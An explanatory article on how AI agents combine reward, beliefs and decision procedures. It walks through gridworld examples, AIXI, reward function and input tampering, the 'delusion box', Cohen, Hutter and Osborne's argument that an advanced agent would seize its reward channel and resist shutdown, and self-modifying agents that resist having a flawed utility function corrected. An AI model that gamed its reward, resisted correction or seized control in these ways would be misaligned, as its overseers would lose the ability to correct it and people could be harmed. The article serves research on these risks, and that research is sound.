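# Separating reward, beliefs and decision procedure in the design of AI agents

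## The three parts of an agent and how they produce a choice

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. Examples include a chess program, a warehouse robot and a program that books flights. Researchers often describe an agent as having three parts: a reward that scores outcomes as better or worse, beliefs about what is true and what each action would bring about, and a decision procedure that uses the scores and predictions to pick an action. This description has its roots in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. It appeals to engineers because separate parts would let them improve an agent's knowledge without changing its goals, or the reverse.

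The reward function assigns a number to a state of the world, a history of observations or a belief, and the agent is meant to make that number large. The world model predicts what the agent will observe, or what will happen, after each action. The belief state summarizes the agent's past observations and actions, often as a probability distribution over the facts the agent cannot see. The decision procedure is the rule or search that uses beliefs and a reward function to choose an action, and it is called a planner when it looks ahead.

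"World model" is the most ambiguous of these terms, since researchers in computer vision also use it for programs that generate video. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey not yet peer-reviewed, treats the reward and the rule for choosing actions as separate from the world model, though both use its predictions.

### One formula for a choice

The standard account of how the parts combine is expected utility theory, whose slogan, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is "choose the act with the highest expected utility". With beliefs and predictions written out separately, the expected utility of an action $a$ is

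$$EU(a)=\sum_{s} b(s)\sum_{x} P(x\mid s,a)\,U(x)$$

Here $b(s)$ is the probability the agent gives to the world being in state $s$, taken from its belief state. $P(x\mid s,a)$ is the probability that outcome $x$ follows if the agent takes action $a$ in that state, which the world model supplies. $U(x)$ is the worth of the outcome. Under the decision procedure, the agent weights each outcome's worth by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the largest total. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rivals to expected utility theory, treats the weighting and adding as a separate component from the utility and probability functions, and sorts the rival theories by which component they reject.

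In the encyclopedia's example, a walker is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Getting wet is worth 0, staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 5, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes the umbrella. In the table, one part changes at a time while the others stay the same.

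| What changes | Take the umbrella | Leave it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 4 | Take |
| Belief: chance of rain falls to 0.4 | 5 | 6 | Leave |
| Utility: wet 2, dry with umbrella 4, dry and free 8 | 4 | 4.4 | Leave |
| Procedure: compare only the best outcomes | 5 | 10 | Leave |

Changing the utilities changes the walker's choice even though the three outcomes keep the same ranking, because the gaps between them are different. At first, taking the umbrella raises the walker's utility by 5 in rain and lowers it by 5 in sunshine, so the walker takes it because rain is more likely. With the new utilities, taking it adds only 2 in rain and subtracts 4 in sunshine, so at a 0.6 chance of rain the walker leaves it behind. A designer who ranks every outcome correctly can therefore still build an agent that picks the wrong action. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number,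 or adding the same number to each, never changes which action has the highest expected utility.

The rule in the last row is called maximax. Its pessimistic counterpart, maximin, picks the action whose worst outcome is best. With the second set of utilities, maximin favours taking the umbrella (a worst case of 4, against 2 for leaving it), while expected utility favours leaving it. Neither maximax nor maximin uses the probabilities, so an agent that follows either rule can have an accurate forecast of the chance of rain that has no effect on its choice.

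All three changes lead the walker to set out without an umbrella, so a bystander cannot tell which one is responsible. Theorists disagree about how far even a full record of choices would determine an agent's beliefs and utilities. They also disagree about what it means to give an outcome a probability "on the supposition that" the agent takes an action. Causal decision theory uses the probabilities of states together with what the action would bring about in each, while evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence about the state. The two theories agree in the umbrella example because carrying an umbrella is not evidence of rain.

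### The rocks-and-diamonds game

Most AI agents make a series of choices, each of which changes the situation for the next. The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the world is in some state $S_t$, the agent takes an action $A_t$, and a transition function $T(s'\mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state. Each state has a reward $R_t$. A standard reinforcement learning agent, which learns how to act from these rewards, maximises their expected sum over all time steps.

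Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the model with a small gridworld, a board of square cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time. The board holds three rocks, one diamond and a goal area. The agent pushes an object by walking into it from a neighbouring cell. At time $t$ the reward is

$$R_t = \text{diamonds in the goal area} - \text{rocks in the goal area}$$

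The best plan is to bring the diamond in quickly and keep the rocks out. The agent receives reward at every step the diamond is inside, so in a ten-step episode, a diamond that arrives at step 4 and stays earns 7 in total, while one that arrives at step 8 earns 3. A single rock brought in alongside the diamond cancels that reward for as long as both remain.

An MDP assumes that time comes in steps, with a definite state and action at each, that the agent can select its actions freely, and that the next state depends only on the present state and action, with probabilities that stay the same over time. Everitt and his co-authors find these assumptions fairly mild, since the state can be as large as the state of the whole universe. They are more suspicious of the assumption that a designer can attach a number to each state such that collecting the most reward amounts to doing the task. They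 therefore distinguish the intended reward function, which captures what the designers want scored, from the implemented one, the program or process that does the scoring. The two are the same in the plain game, but they can differ once the agent is able to tamper with the scoring by improperly changing either the rule or the information fed to it.

The game also helps to separate reward, value and value function, three terms that writers often confuse. At step 1, with the diamond still on the board, the reward is 0. The value of that position is 7 if the agent can get the diamond into the goal area by step 4 and no rocks follow it. A value function is a learned estimate of this total future reward, and it depends on the world model and the agent's skill as well as the reward function. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter's *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* illustrates the difference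 with an agent that learned one value function for the number of rocks in the goal area and another for the number of diamonds. The reward function in force at the time determined which one the agent maximised.

Utility is the broadest of the three terms. It is a numerical ranking of outcomes that a decision procedure uses to compare actions, and the agent need not receive it as a signal. Contemporary decision theorists mostly treat utility as a measure of preference, so giving one outcome more utility than another just means that the agent prefers it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) calls an agent's utility "a kind of fiction". After training, engineers often freeze an agent and deploy it with no reward signal. The agent still acts as if it were maximising the reward it had in training, and the paper argues that this is enough to predict what it will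 do.

### What the agent cannot see

In the plain game the agent sees the whole board. A partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, drops that convenience. The agent receives an observation $o$, which depends on the state through a probability $O(o\mid s)$, and it has to work from a belief state. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, it revises its belief $b$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') \propto O(o\mid s')\sum_{s}T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

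The sum is the world model's prediction of the state after the action. The factor in front of it raises the probability of states in which the observation was likely.

Suppose the board holds three rocks and one diamond, which look alike in poor light. The object next to the agent has a 0.25 chance of being the diamond. Pushing it into the goal area would earn an expected 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per step, so the agent should leave it alone. Then a camera labels the object a diamond. The camera gives that label to 80% of diamonds and, by mistake, to 20% of rocks, so the chance that the object is the diamond rises to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.15), or about 0.57. The expected reward for pushing it in becomes about +0.14 per step, so the agent should now push it, even though its reward function hasn't changed.

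Partial observation also brings up the matter of what exactly the numbers attach to. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an essay that analyses agents by drawing a sharp boundary between agent and environment, distinguishes four things a utility function can range over:

- States of the environment. A machine that maximises the number of paperclips in the universe is of this kind, and so is an agent that scores where the diamond really is.
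- Observations. The essay's example is a video-game agent that values the sight of a high score. On the dim board, such an agent would score the camera's label.
- Actions. The essay imagines a "twitch-bot" for which twitching is the whole of the good. The gridworld counterpart would score each push upwards, wherever it led.
- Internal states. A robot that values only its own happiness belongs here, as would an agent that scores its own confidence that the diamond is in the goal area.

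An agent can also attach utility to both states and actions, as a person does who promotes the general good but refuses to lie. On the fully visible board, scoring the state and scoring the observation produce the same behaviour, because each picture matches exactly one arrangement of objects. The same is true of many toy problems, so a designer who tests an agent only on them will not discover which of the two functions it has. On the dim board, a mislabelled rock satisfies one function but not the other.

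### Reading a causal influence diagram

Much of the argument about reward concerns what an agent would have reason to influence to get a high score. Researchers analyse this with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of the decisions, chance events and rewards in a problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the utilities it maximises, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can causally affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides. The notation is still in use, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) adopts it to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

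In the diagram of the plain game, a dotted arrow runs from the first state to the first action. Solid arrows run from that state and action to the second state, and from each state to its reward. This pattern repeats at every step. If the agent does not know the reward rule, the modeller adds a circle for it, with solid arrows to the rewards and no dotted arrow to any decision. Dotted arrows from past states, actions and rewards show the evidence the agent can use to infer the rule.

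An instrumental goal is an event that the agent can cause and that raises its reward. In the diagram, influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a utility. Every such path in the plain game runs through the state of the board, so the agent can raise its reward only by moving objects. Rewriting the reward rule is not a possible instrumental goal here only because the modeller drew no arrow from any action to the rule, so this conclusion depends on the diagram being accurate.

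If every route from a circle to the utilities passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that circle is to make it more informative. Wiping the lens of the dim camera would be an instrumental goal of this kind.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves that the path criterion is exact for diagrams with a single decision. Such a diagram admits an incentive to control something if and only if a path runs from the decision through that thing to a utility. "Admits" means that at least one set of probabilities and utilities fitting the diagram creates the incentive. Others may not, because an arrow allows an influence but does not guarantee one. A missing path therefore rules out an instrumental goal, but a path does not prove that the agent has one.

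One example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so changing those opinions may be a means to reward. The proposed fix is to reward the system for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts. Changing the user's opinions then no longer affects the reward, provided the model predicts what the original user would click and has not absorbed the effect of earlier posts. The posts may still change opinions as a side effect, which the criterion does not cover. A diagram also cannot show which of two incentives is stronger, and it helps little when the causal relationships are unknown or change over time.

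### Dividing the parts in practice

Software designers made this kind of division explicit decades ago, in belief-desire-intention architectures. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes beliefs as the agent's information, desires as the goals it may pursue, and intentions as the plans it has adopted. Intentions have no counterpart in the expected-utility formula, which an agent could recompute at every step. A belief-desire-intention agent halfway through pushing a diamond keeps pushing, and reconsiders only when something relevant changes, such as a rock appearing in its path. This makes the agent more predictable, but it risks continuing with an outdated plan. Nowaczyk applies the scheme to present-day agents built on generative models, in which memory serves as beliefs, goals and constraints as desires, and queued plans and tool calls as intentions.

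Researchers agree far less on where to draw the boundaries between the parts. In conventional reinforcement learning, the agent receives reward as a signal from outside. A second approach has the agent judge every plan by its current reward function, including plans that would change that function. A third computes reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, so misleading observations don't add to the reward once the agent knows they are misleading. A fourth treats the true reward as unknown to the agent, which must learn it from evidence such as human behaviour. Some engineers would go further and build separate systems to model the world, plan and evaluate. Other researchers disagree with all five approaches and argue that no design can fully separate the parts.

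## The view that reward should come from outside the agent

In conventional reinforcement learning, the agent receives its reward as a number alongside its other observations, and contains no statement of what is good. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, applied this division to AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. He describes the agent and its environment as two machines. In each cycle, the agent sends an action and the environment sends back an input. Neither machine can read the other's working memory.

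The two machines, the agent and its environment, have symmetrical roles until Hutter splits the agent's input into an ordinary observation and a reward. He does this because people will be the agent's environment, and they want to dictate to the agent what is good and bad, "not the other way round".

### The AIXI equation

Let $h_{<t}$ stand for everything the agent has done and received before step $t$, and let each input $e_j$ consist of an observation $o_j$ and a reward $r_j$. AIXI then chooses

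$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma^{k-t}r_k\Big]\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}w_\nu\prod_{j=t}^{m}\nu(e_j\mid h_{<j}a_j)$$

The notation follows *Quantum AIXI* (2025), except that the sum over environments comes last here, because the agent must plan without knowing which environment it is in. The equation is easiest to read from right to left.

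- $\nu$ is one hypothesis about the environment, in effect a computer program that gives a probability for each possible input after each action. The product is the probability that this hypothesis gives to a whole future.
- $w_\nu$ is the agent's present confidence in that hypothesis. It starts at $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\nu$, so each extra bit halves the starting weight. Bayes' rule then shifts weight towards hypotheses that predicted the history well.
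- The bracket adds up the rewards from now until the last step of the agent's life, $m$. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is less than 1, makes later rewards count for less.
- The alternating sums and maxima are the planning. Each sum averages over the inputs that might arrive, and each maximum picks the best action once one of them has.

Suppose that in the rocks-and-diamonds game the hypothesis "diamonds earn reward" takes 20 bits to write and "rocks earn reward" takes 22. The diamond hypothesis then starts with four times the weight of the rock hypothesis. If AIXI pushes a rock into the goal area and receives −1, it discards the rock hypothesis. It runs this test only when it expects the information to gain it more reward over the remaining steps than it would lose by testing. Nobody has to program that trade-off separately, because the later maxima in the equation already depend on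 what the agent will have learned by then.

The hypotheses and their weights are AIXI's beliefs, and the maxima and sums are its decision procedure. AIXI has no built-in reward function. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as treating all computable reward functions, like all computable dynamics, as hypotheses about the world. AIXI therefore has beliefs about what increases its reward instead of a goal with specific content.

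No computer can run AIXI exactly. Hutter's computable version, AIXI*tl*, considers only programs up to length $l$ that run for up to time $t$, and still needs computing time of the order of $t\cdot 2^l$. Even with unlimited computing, AIXI's performance depends on its starting weights, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains. Under a "dogmatic prior", the agent is so sure that departing from some arbitrary routine will bring zero reward for ever that it never does so.

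### What the division offers

The first attraction of this view is that the same interface works for every task. Hutter shows how to recast sequence prediction, strategic games, function minimisation and learning from labelled examples as reward maximisation. A designer can change the task by changing the source of the reward, without changing the agent.

The designer also doesn't need to understand how the agent represents the world. Michael Cohen, a researcher who is mostly critical of this design, explains why that matters in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A numerical reward has an obvious place in a program that picks actions. Someone could type "make the world better" into a computer, he says, but there is no clear way to turn that text, together with the agent's actions and observations, into a program that picks actions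 accordingly.

Finally, a reward defined on the agent's inputs still works however the agent's beliefs change. An agent might replace its map of square cells with a theory of particles in which nothing corresponds to a diamond. The rewards it has already received keep their values, and the agent can still look for actions that bring more reward. If the reward function instead scored the diamonds in the agent's own model, someone would have to identify the diamonds again in the new model.

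The same property causes the trouble, because a reward of 1 still counts as 1 when the agent knows that no diamond produced it.

### Changing the reward rule

Someone has to build the process that sends the reward, and that process sits in the same world as the agent, which may be able to interfere with it. Everitt and colleagues divide such interference into two kinds, one of which is reward function tampering. Designers usually rely on certain conditions to make the implemented reward function match the intended one, such as the agent leaving its source code and training feedback alone. An agent tampers with the reward function when it influences the implemented function by causing some of those conditions to fail. In one partly real example, a bug in some versions of *Super Mario* lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves, and a capable agent could use it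 to set the score directly.

They build the problem into a version of rocks and diamonds with one diamond and two rocks. Two special tiles hold the parameters $\Theta_{\text{diamond}}$ and $\Theta_{\text{rock}}$, and the reward the agent observes is

$$R_t=\Theta_{\text{diamond}}\cdot\text{diamonds in the goal area}+\Theta_{\text{rock}}\cdot\text{rocks in the goal area}$$

Each parameter flips between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on its tile. The initial setting wrongly rewards rocks and penalises the diamond. If the agent passes the tile where the user stands, the parameters take their intended values. The designers intend the agent to pass the user and stay off the parameter tiles. The table compares the reward per step once the agent has finished moving objects.

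| What the agent does | Objects brought in | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the user, leaves the tiles alone | The diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user, leaves the tiles alone | Both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Sets both parameters to +1 | The diamond and both rocks | 3 | −1 |

Given enough time, an optimal standard agent takes the last option. It makes no error in its beliefs or planning, since 3 is the largest number available. In a causal influence diagram, arrows now run from the agent's action to the reward rule and from the rule to the reward, so changing the rule is a possible instrumental goal.

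This behaviour counts as tampering only because the designers have labelled some tiles as the reward function and said how the agent ought to treat them. A standard agent has no access to those labels. In the mathematics alone, stepping on a tile and pushing a diamond are both moves that change the state and raise the reward. One response is to keep the scoring rule but have the agent judge its plans by the rule in force now, which removes the direct gain from flipping a tile.

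### Faking what the rule sees

In reward input tampering, the agent corrupts the information the reward rule uses without changing the rule itself. For example, a self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived without moving. In the gridworld version, the agent sees only four cells, up and to the right of itself, and its reward depends on the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. One special tile adds a fake diamond to the view and another adds a fake rock. The fakes follow the agent around, like pictures taped to a camera lens, and trying to add a fifth clears them all. The agent can get the most reward without moving the real diamond, by visiting the fake-diamond tile until fake diamonds fill its view and then walking to the goal area.

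When the agent and the reward function share a camera, blinding the reward function also blinds the agent, which may need a clear view to find its way. Everitt and colleagues point out that this deterrent disappears if the two have separate cameras, because the agent can then blind the reward function and still see.

In principle, an outside reward can prevent this kind of tampering if it depends on the whole history of actions and observations. On this board, the reward function could give reward only if the agent takes one step up, takes one step to the right and stops. Such a function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, but a designer who could write the function down could program the policy directly. This approach also does not stop the agent from replacing the reward function, because a function that has been replaced can no longer penalise anything.

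### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau had already studied the general form of input tampering in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagine a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's sensors that can change observations before the agent receives them. Each action consists of an ordinary act and a short program that sets how the box changes the next observation. At first the box passes observations through unchanged. They ask what four AIXI-like agents would do with the box.

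The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1. Let $p$ be its confidence that it has such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar r+(1-p)$, which assumes the maximum reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box by the time $p$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$. For example, if it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will use the box by the time it is more than two-thirds sure it has one.

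The goal-seeking agent has no reward channel. Its built-in utility function gives it credit for observations that show its goal has been achieved. It also uses the box, to produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success. The prediction-seeking agent, which gains utility by correctly predicting its next input, feeds itself an easily predicted sequence. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it gains utility by ruling out hypotheses about its environment, and inputs it wrote itself rule out very little.

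The goal-seeking agent shows that moving the scoring inside the agent does not solve the problem if the score still depends on observations. The knowledge-seeking agent resists the box, and Ring and Orseau suggest it may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence. But its only aim is to learn, so it does not help a designer who wants diamonds in the goal area.

Ring and Orseau next allow the environment to read and change the agent's code, which puts that code at risk. In a simplified case, where the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that always receives zero, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose sole purpose is to keep its code intact. It can fake its reward and still receive true information about threats, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations, which leaves them unable to see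 danger. They present most of these results as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems. The results concern idealised agents, so they describe what such agents have an incentive to do, but not how soon a real system would do it.

### When the reward is simply wrong

Reward can mislead an agent that has interfered with nothing. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, cite an agent trained on a boat-racing game, which discovered that it could circle in a lagoon hitting the same targets for a high score while losing every race. They also imagine a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum. To cover all such cases, they extend the Markov decision process with a corruption function $C_s$, which turns the true reward in state $s$ into the observed one:

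$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

Here $\dot R$ is the true reward function and $\hat R$ the observed one. Failure is measured by regret, the amount of true reward an agent loses compared with an agent that knew the facts from the start. The main negative result is that if any reward function and any corruption are possible, no agent can bring its worst-case regret below half of the worst regret that any agent could suffer.

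The proof compares two worlds. In the first, true rewards lie between 0 and 1. The second replaces every true reward $r$ with $1-r$ and changes the corruption so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent behaves identically in both worlds because it cannot tell them apart, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at every step. Over ten steps, an agent that earns 7 in the first world earns 3 in the second. If a fully informed agent could earn 10 in either world, this agent falls short by 3 in the first and 7 in the second. No policy can reduce the larger shortfall below 5. Similarly, the robot may suspect that the shower reward is false, but its observations cannot rule out that the reward for baking cakes is the false one.

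The theorem allows for any possible corruption of the reward, but designers can usually rule some out. They might guarantee accurate reward in certain states, such as the agent's home laboratory, and limit how many others can be corrupt. Even then, agents that use Bayes' rule to correct for corruption can still do almost as badly as possible. The paper finds it more promising to give the agent evidence other than the reward it observes, and to randomise its choices so that it does not simply seek the highest observed reward. Randomising, which changes the agent's decision procedure but not its reward, helps when states with high true reward greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

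### Why an advanced agent might seize the reward channel

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) extend this ambiguity to agents far more capable than any gridworld player. They claim that an agent that learns its goal from observations can never tell whether that goal is the reward signal itself or what the signal represents.

Cohen and his colleagues imagine that the designer has a magic box that displays a perfectly accurate score for how good the world is, from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as reward. Two hypotheses then fit the agent's whole history equally well: reward equals the number on the box (the "distal" model), or reward equals the number the camera sees (the "proximal" model). Holding a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera would show that the distal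 model is wrong. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen explains the six assumptions that lead from this set-up to disaster, and the hosts press him on several of them.

1. *The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.* Cohen gives the example of an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another and has to discover what scores in each. Some critics deny that training produces agents that aim at reward at all. He replies that an agent which must learn new goals as it goes has to treat some observation as evidence of what they are.
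2. *It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so sees the value of information.* This isn't inevitable. Cohen has himself designed an agent for which it fails, but he expects ordinary progress to produce agents for which it holds.
3. *It does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.* For a chess program this assumption fails, since "I am rewarded for winning" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on planet Earth that judges chess games. One host suggests putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training, to teach the agent that such readings don't count. Cohen replies by imagining a button that marks those rewards as wrong. The proximal model can adapt by adding "unless someone has pressed the button". He leaves open whether many such complications could make it too complex for the agent to consider.
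4. *Experiments are cheap.* Holding up a sheet of paper costs little to an agent that plans over years. To one that cares only about its next five rewards, a test uses up much of the time that matters, so Cohen accepts that a sufficiently short-sighted agent should not behave this way.
5. *Some course of action would give it lasting control of its reward.* A host asks why it wouldn't just overwrite the number in its own memory. People would notice and switch it off, Cohen says, so the trick pays over the long term only if nobody can intervene.
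6. *It can beat less capable opponents when winning is possible.* Using other advanced agents as guards doesn't reassure him. If they too maximise reward, the first agent can offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they have no reason to refuse.

An agent that satisfied all six would put every resource it could get into protecting the channel, including energy that people need to grow food, because each further precaution makes the loss of future reward slightly less likely. Members of the team concluded in an article about the paper for The Decoder that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

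Much of the argument depends on the assumption about bias, whose plausibility varies with the task as well as the agent. It is least plausible for closed games and most plausible for work that requires an agent to understand cameras, computers and the people who run them. The assumptions about power matter only for the catastrophic conclusion. An agent on the board with reward tiles tampers without controlling anything beyond the board, because nobody there can stop it. Cohen doubts that moderately capable agents would tamper visibly, since people would shut them down, but the threat of shutdown deters only an agent that foresees it and cares about the reward it would lose.

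### Letting the designer choose the utility function

Hutter has since worked on a version of AIXI that does not need the reward signal. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) start from the argument that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they sent. They suggest that designers may want a modular, user-specified utility function for alignment. They replace the sum of rewards with a function that scores the agent's entire history of actions and inputs, and leave the rest of AIXI unchanged.

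Some such utility functions have no optimal policy. Suppose an agent earns utility only once, when it first brings in the diamond, and the amount is $1-1/t$ at step $t$. Bringing it in at step 10 is worth 0.9 and at step 100 is worth 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which here means that a long enough opening stretch of a history determines the history's utility to any desired precision.

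Some of the programs in AIXI's belief distribution stop making predictions after a finite number of steps, and no algorithm can filter them all out. With ordinary reward, the usual interpretation is that the agent has died and receives nothing more. With a general utility function, the designer must choose between that interpretation and treating the missing predictions as ignorance. For the second option, the paper examines a pessimistic rule that assumes the worst continuation the utility function allows.

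Whether silence is taken to mean death or ignorance can change what the agent does, even when its beliefs, rewards and available actions stay the same. In one of their examples, a safe action always brings reward 1, while a risky one brings reward 2 but has a one-in-two chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first reward has a weight of one half, and the weight halves at each later step. If silence means death, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent should play safe. If silence means ignorance and the lowest possible reward is 1, each missing step counts as 1. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, and the agent should take the risk.

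Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and do not claim to have solved tampering. Their agent would have no reward channel to seize, but its utility function still depends on its actions and inputs. If a designer makes it value histories in which the camera shows a diamond in the goal area, it closely resembles Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent and has the same reason to use a delusion box. Because the function can also score actions, the designer could penalise every use of the box, but would first have to recognise every action that amounts to using it.

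## The view that an agent should judge plans by the reward function it has now

On the board with parameter tiles, a standard agent sets both parameters to +1 because it counts each reward under the reward function in force when the reward arrives. A designer can instead make the agent score every predicted future with the reward function it has while it is planning, which is called current-reward optimisation. A plan that includes rewriting the function then gains nothing from the higher scores the new function would give.

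The idea comes from work on programs that can rewrite themselves. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to face the problem of how such a program should judge changes to its own reward function, while designing the Gödel machine (2007). The Gödel machine can change any part of its own code, including its reward function, but only after proving that the change will raise its expected future utility. If it could judge a change by the reward function that the change installs, the best change would be to install a function that gives everything the maximum score. Schmidhuber's solution was to evaluate simulated futures with the present reward function. Everitt and colleagues also find this method in Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), which is better known for proposing that agents should learn their utility functions.

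### The change to the sum

At step $k$, a standard agent maximises the expected sum of future rewards, with each reward computed by whatever reward function the agent has at that future step. A current-reward agent instead uses the reward function it has at step $k$ to evaluate every future step.

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Here $R(S_t;\Theta)$ is the reward for state $S_t$ when the parameters are $\Theta$, and $m$ is the last step. The formulas differ only in a subscript. The agent cannot influence $\Theta_k$, because those parameters were set before it chose its action.

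The board has one diamond and two rocks, and the initial rule wrongly gives +1 for a rock and −1 for the diamond. The table shows the three plans' scores per step, calculated both ways, once the objects are in place.

| Plan | Objects brought in | Score under the rule then in force | Score under the initial rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the user, leave the tiles alone | The diamond | 1 | −1 |
| Avoid the user, leave the tiles alone | Both rocks | 2 | 2 |
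| Set both parameters to +1 | The diamond and both rocks | 3 | 1 |

An agent that chooses plans by the last column leaves the tiles alone, but it also avoids the user and collects rocks, which is the opposite of the task. This behavior keeps both the agent and the designers from changing its bad reward function.

The last column is for an agent that foresees how a new rule would change its later behaviour. An agent that doesn't foresee this can decide differently, so the subscript alone does not determine what a current-reward agent will do.

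### Three ways to value a future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) analysed an agent that can modify itself at will. Each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. This deliberately exaggerates what any real agent could do, because an agent that doesn't modify itself under these conditions should also not do so when it has fewer opportunities.

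They define three value functions, which differ in how they score the future and in their assumptions about later actions. Let $u_t$ be the utility function at step $t$, with values from 0 to 1, and $h_k$ the history up to step $k$.

$$V_{\text{hedonistic}}=\mathbb E_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$V_{\text{ignorant}}=\mathbb E_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

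$$V_{\text{realistic}}=\mathbb E_{\text{actual}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

The average marked "same" is taken over futures in which the agent follows its present policy for every later action. The average marked "actual" is taken over futures in which each later version of the agent follows the policy it will have by then.

In one example, a chess program that enters its moves as text finds a bug that lets a single command replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

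The hedonistic agent sends the command that replaces its utility function with a constant 1. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, this utility adds up to $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$, and no agent can score higher because no utility exceeds 1. The theorem holds whatever the agent does in the world, so the agent may play chess arbitrarily badly. In the worst case it becomes what the paper calls a survival agent, which cares only about preventing anyone from restoring the old function.

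The ignorant agent has no preference about which function it installs, because it predicts that it will go on playing good chess whichever it chooses. Two policies that differ only in a self-modification therefore have the same value, and the agent may damage itself by accident. Designers who picture the agent as outside its environment tend to build this kind, though an agent that fully understands self-modification could also maximise the ignorant value function.

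The realistic agent does not send the command. It predicts that a version of itself content with any position would win fewer games, and it judges that outcome by its current utility function. The proof generalises this reasoning. Suppose the agent starts with an optimal policy and considers a successor that would act worse, by the original utility function, after some possible input. The agent assigns every input a nonzero probability, so choosing that successor would lower its expected utility, and an optimal agent would not do so. Every later version therefore acts as well as the original would have, at least on the histories that actually occur. Bill Hibbard had shown in 2012 that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, but this result also holds for ignorant agents. The 2016 theorem covers all optimal policies, and it still permits harmless rewrites, such as one that makes the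 program faster.

The theorem implies that the agent has no reason to change its utility function, but the agent may still tamper with the function's inputs. For example, a realistic chess agent may hack the program that displays the board so that the agent appears to be winning.

### Goal preservation

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently intelligent system will try to protect its goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions share it. Everitt and colleagues formalised this argument and found that it holds only if the agent foresees how a self-modification would change its later choices and judges the result by its present utility function. A hedonistic agent does not meet the second condition, and it abandons its goals however intelligent it is. Intelligence alone therefore does not guarantee goal preservation, which depends on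 how the designer combined the agent's parts.

Designers may not want an agent to judge plans by its current utility function. If the initial function is wrong, a realistic agent, meaning one that foresees the effects of changes to itself, resists having it fixed. If the function is supposed to improve as the agent learns about human values, the agent has a reason to rewrite itself so that it stops learning. It may also stop itself from trying random actions, because exploring usually lowers utility by its current estimate.

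### Two responses to a changing goal

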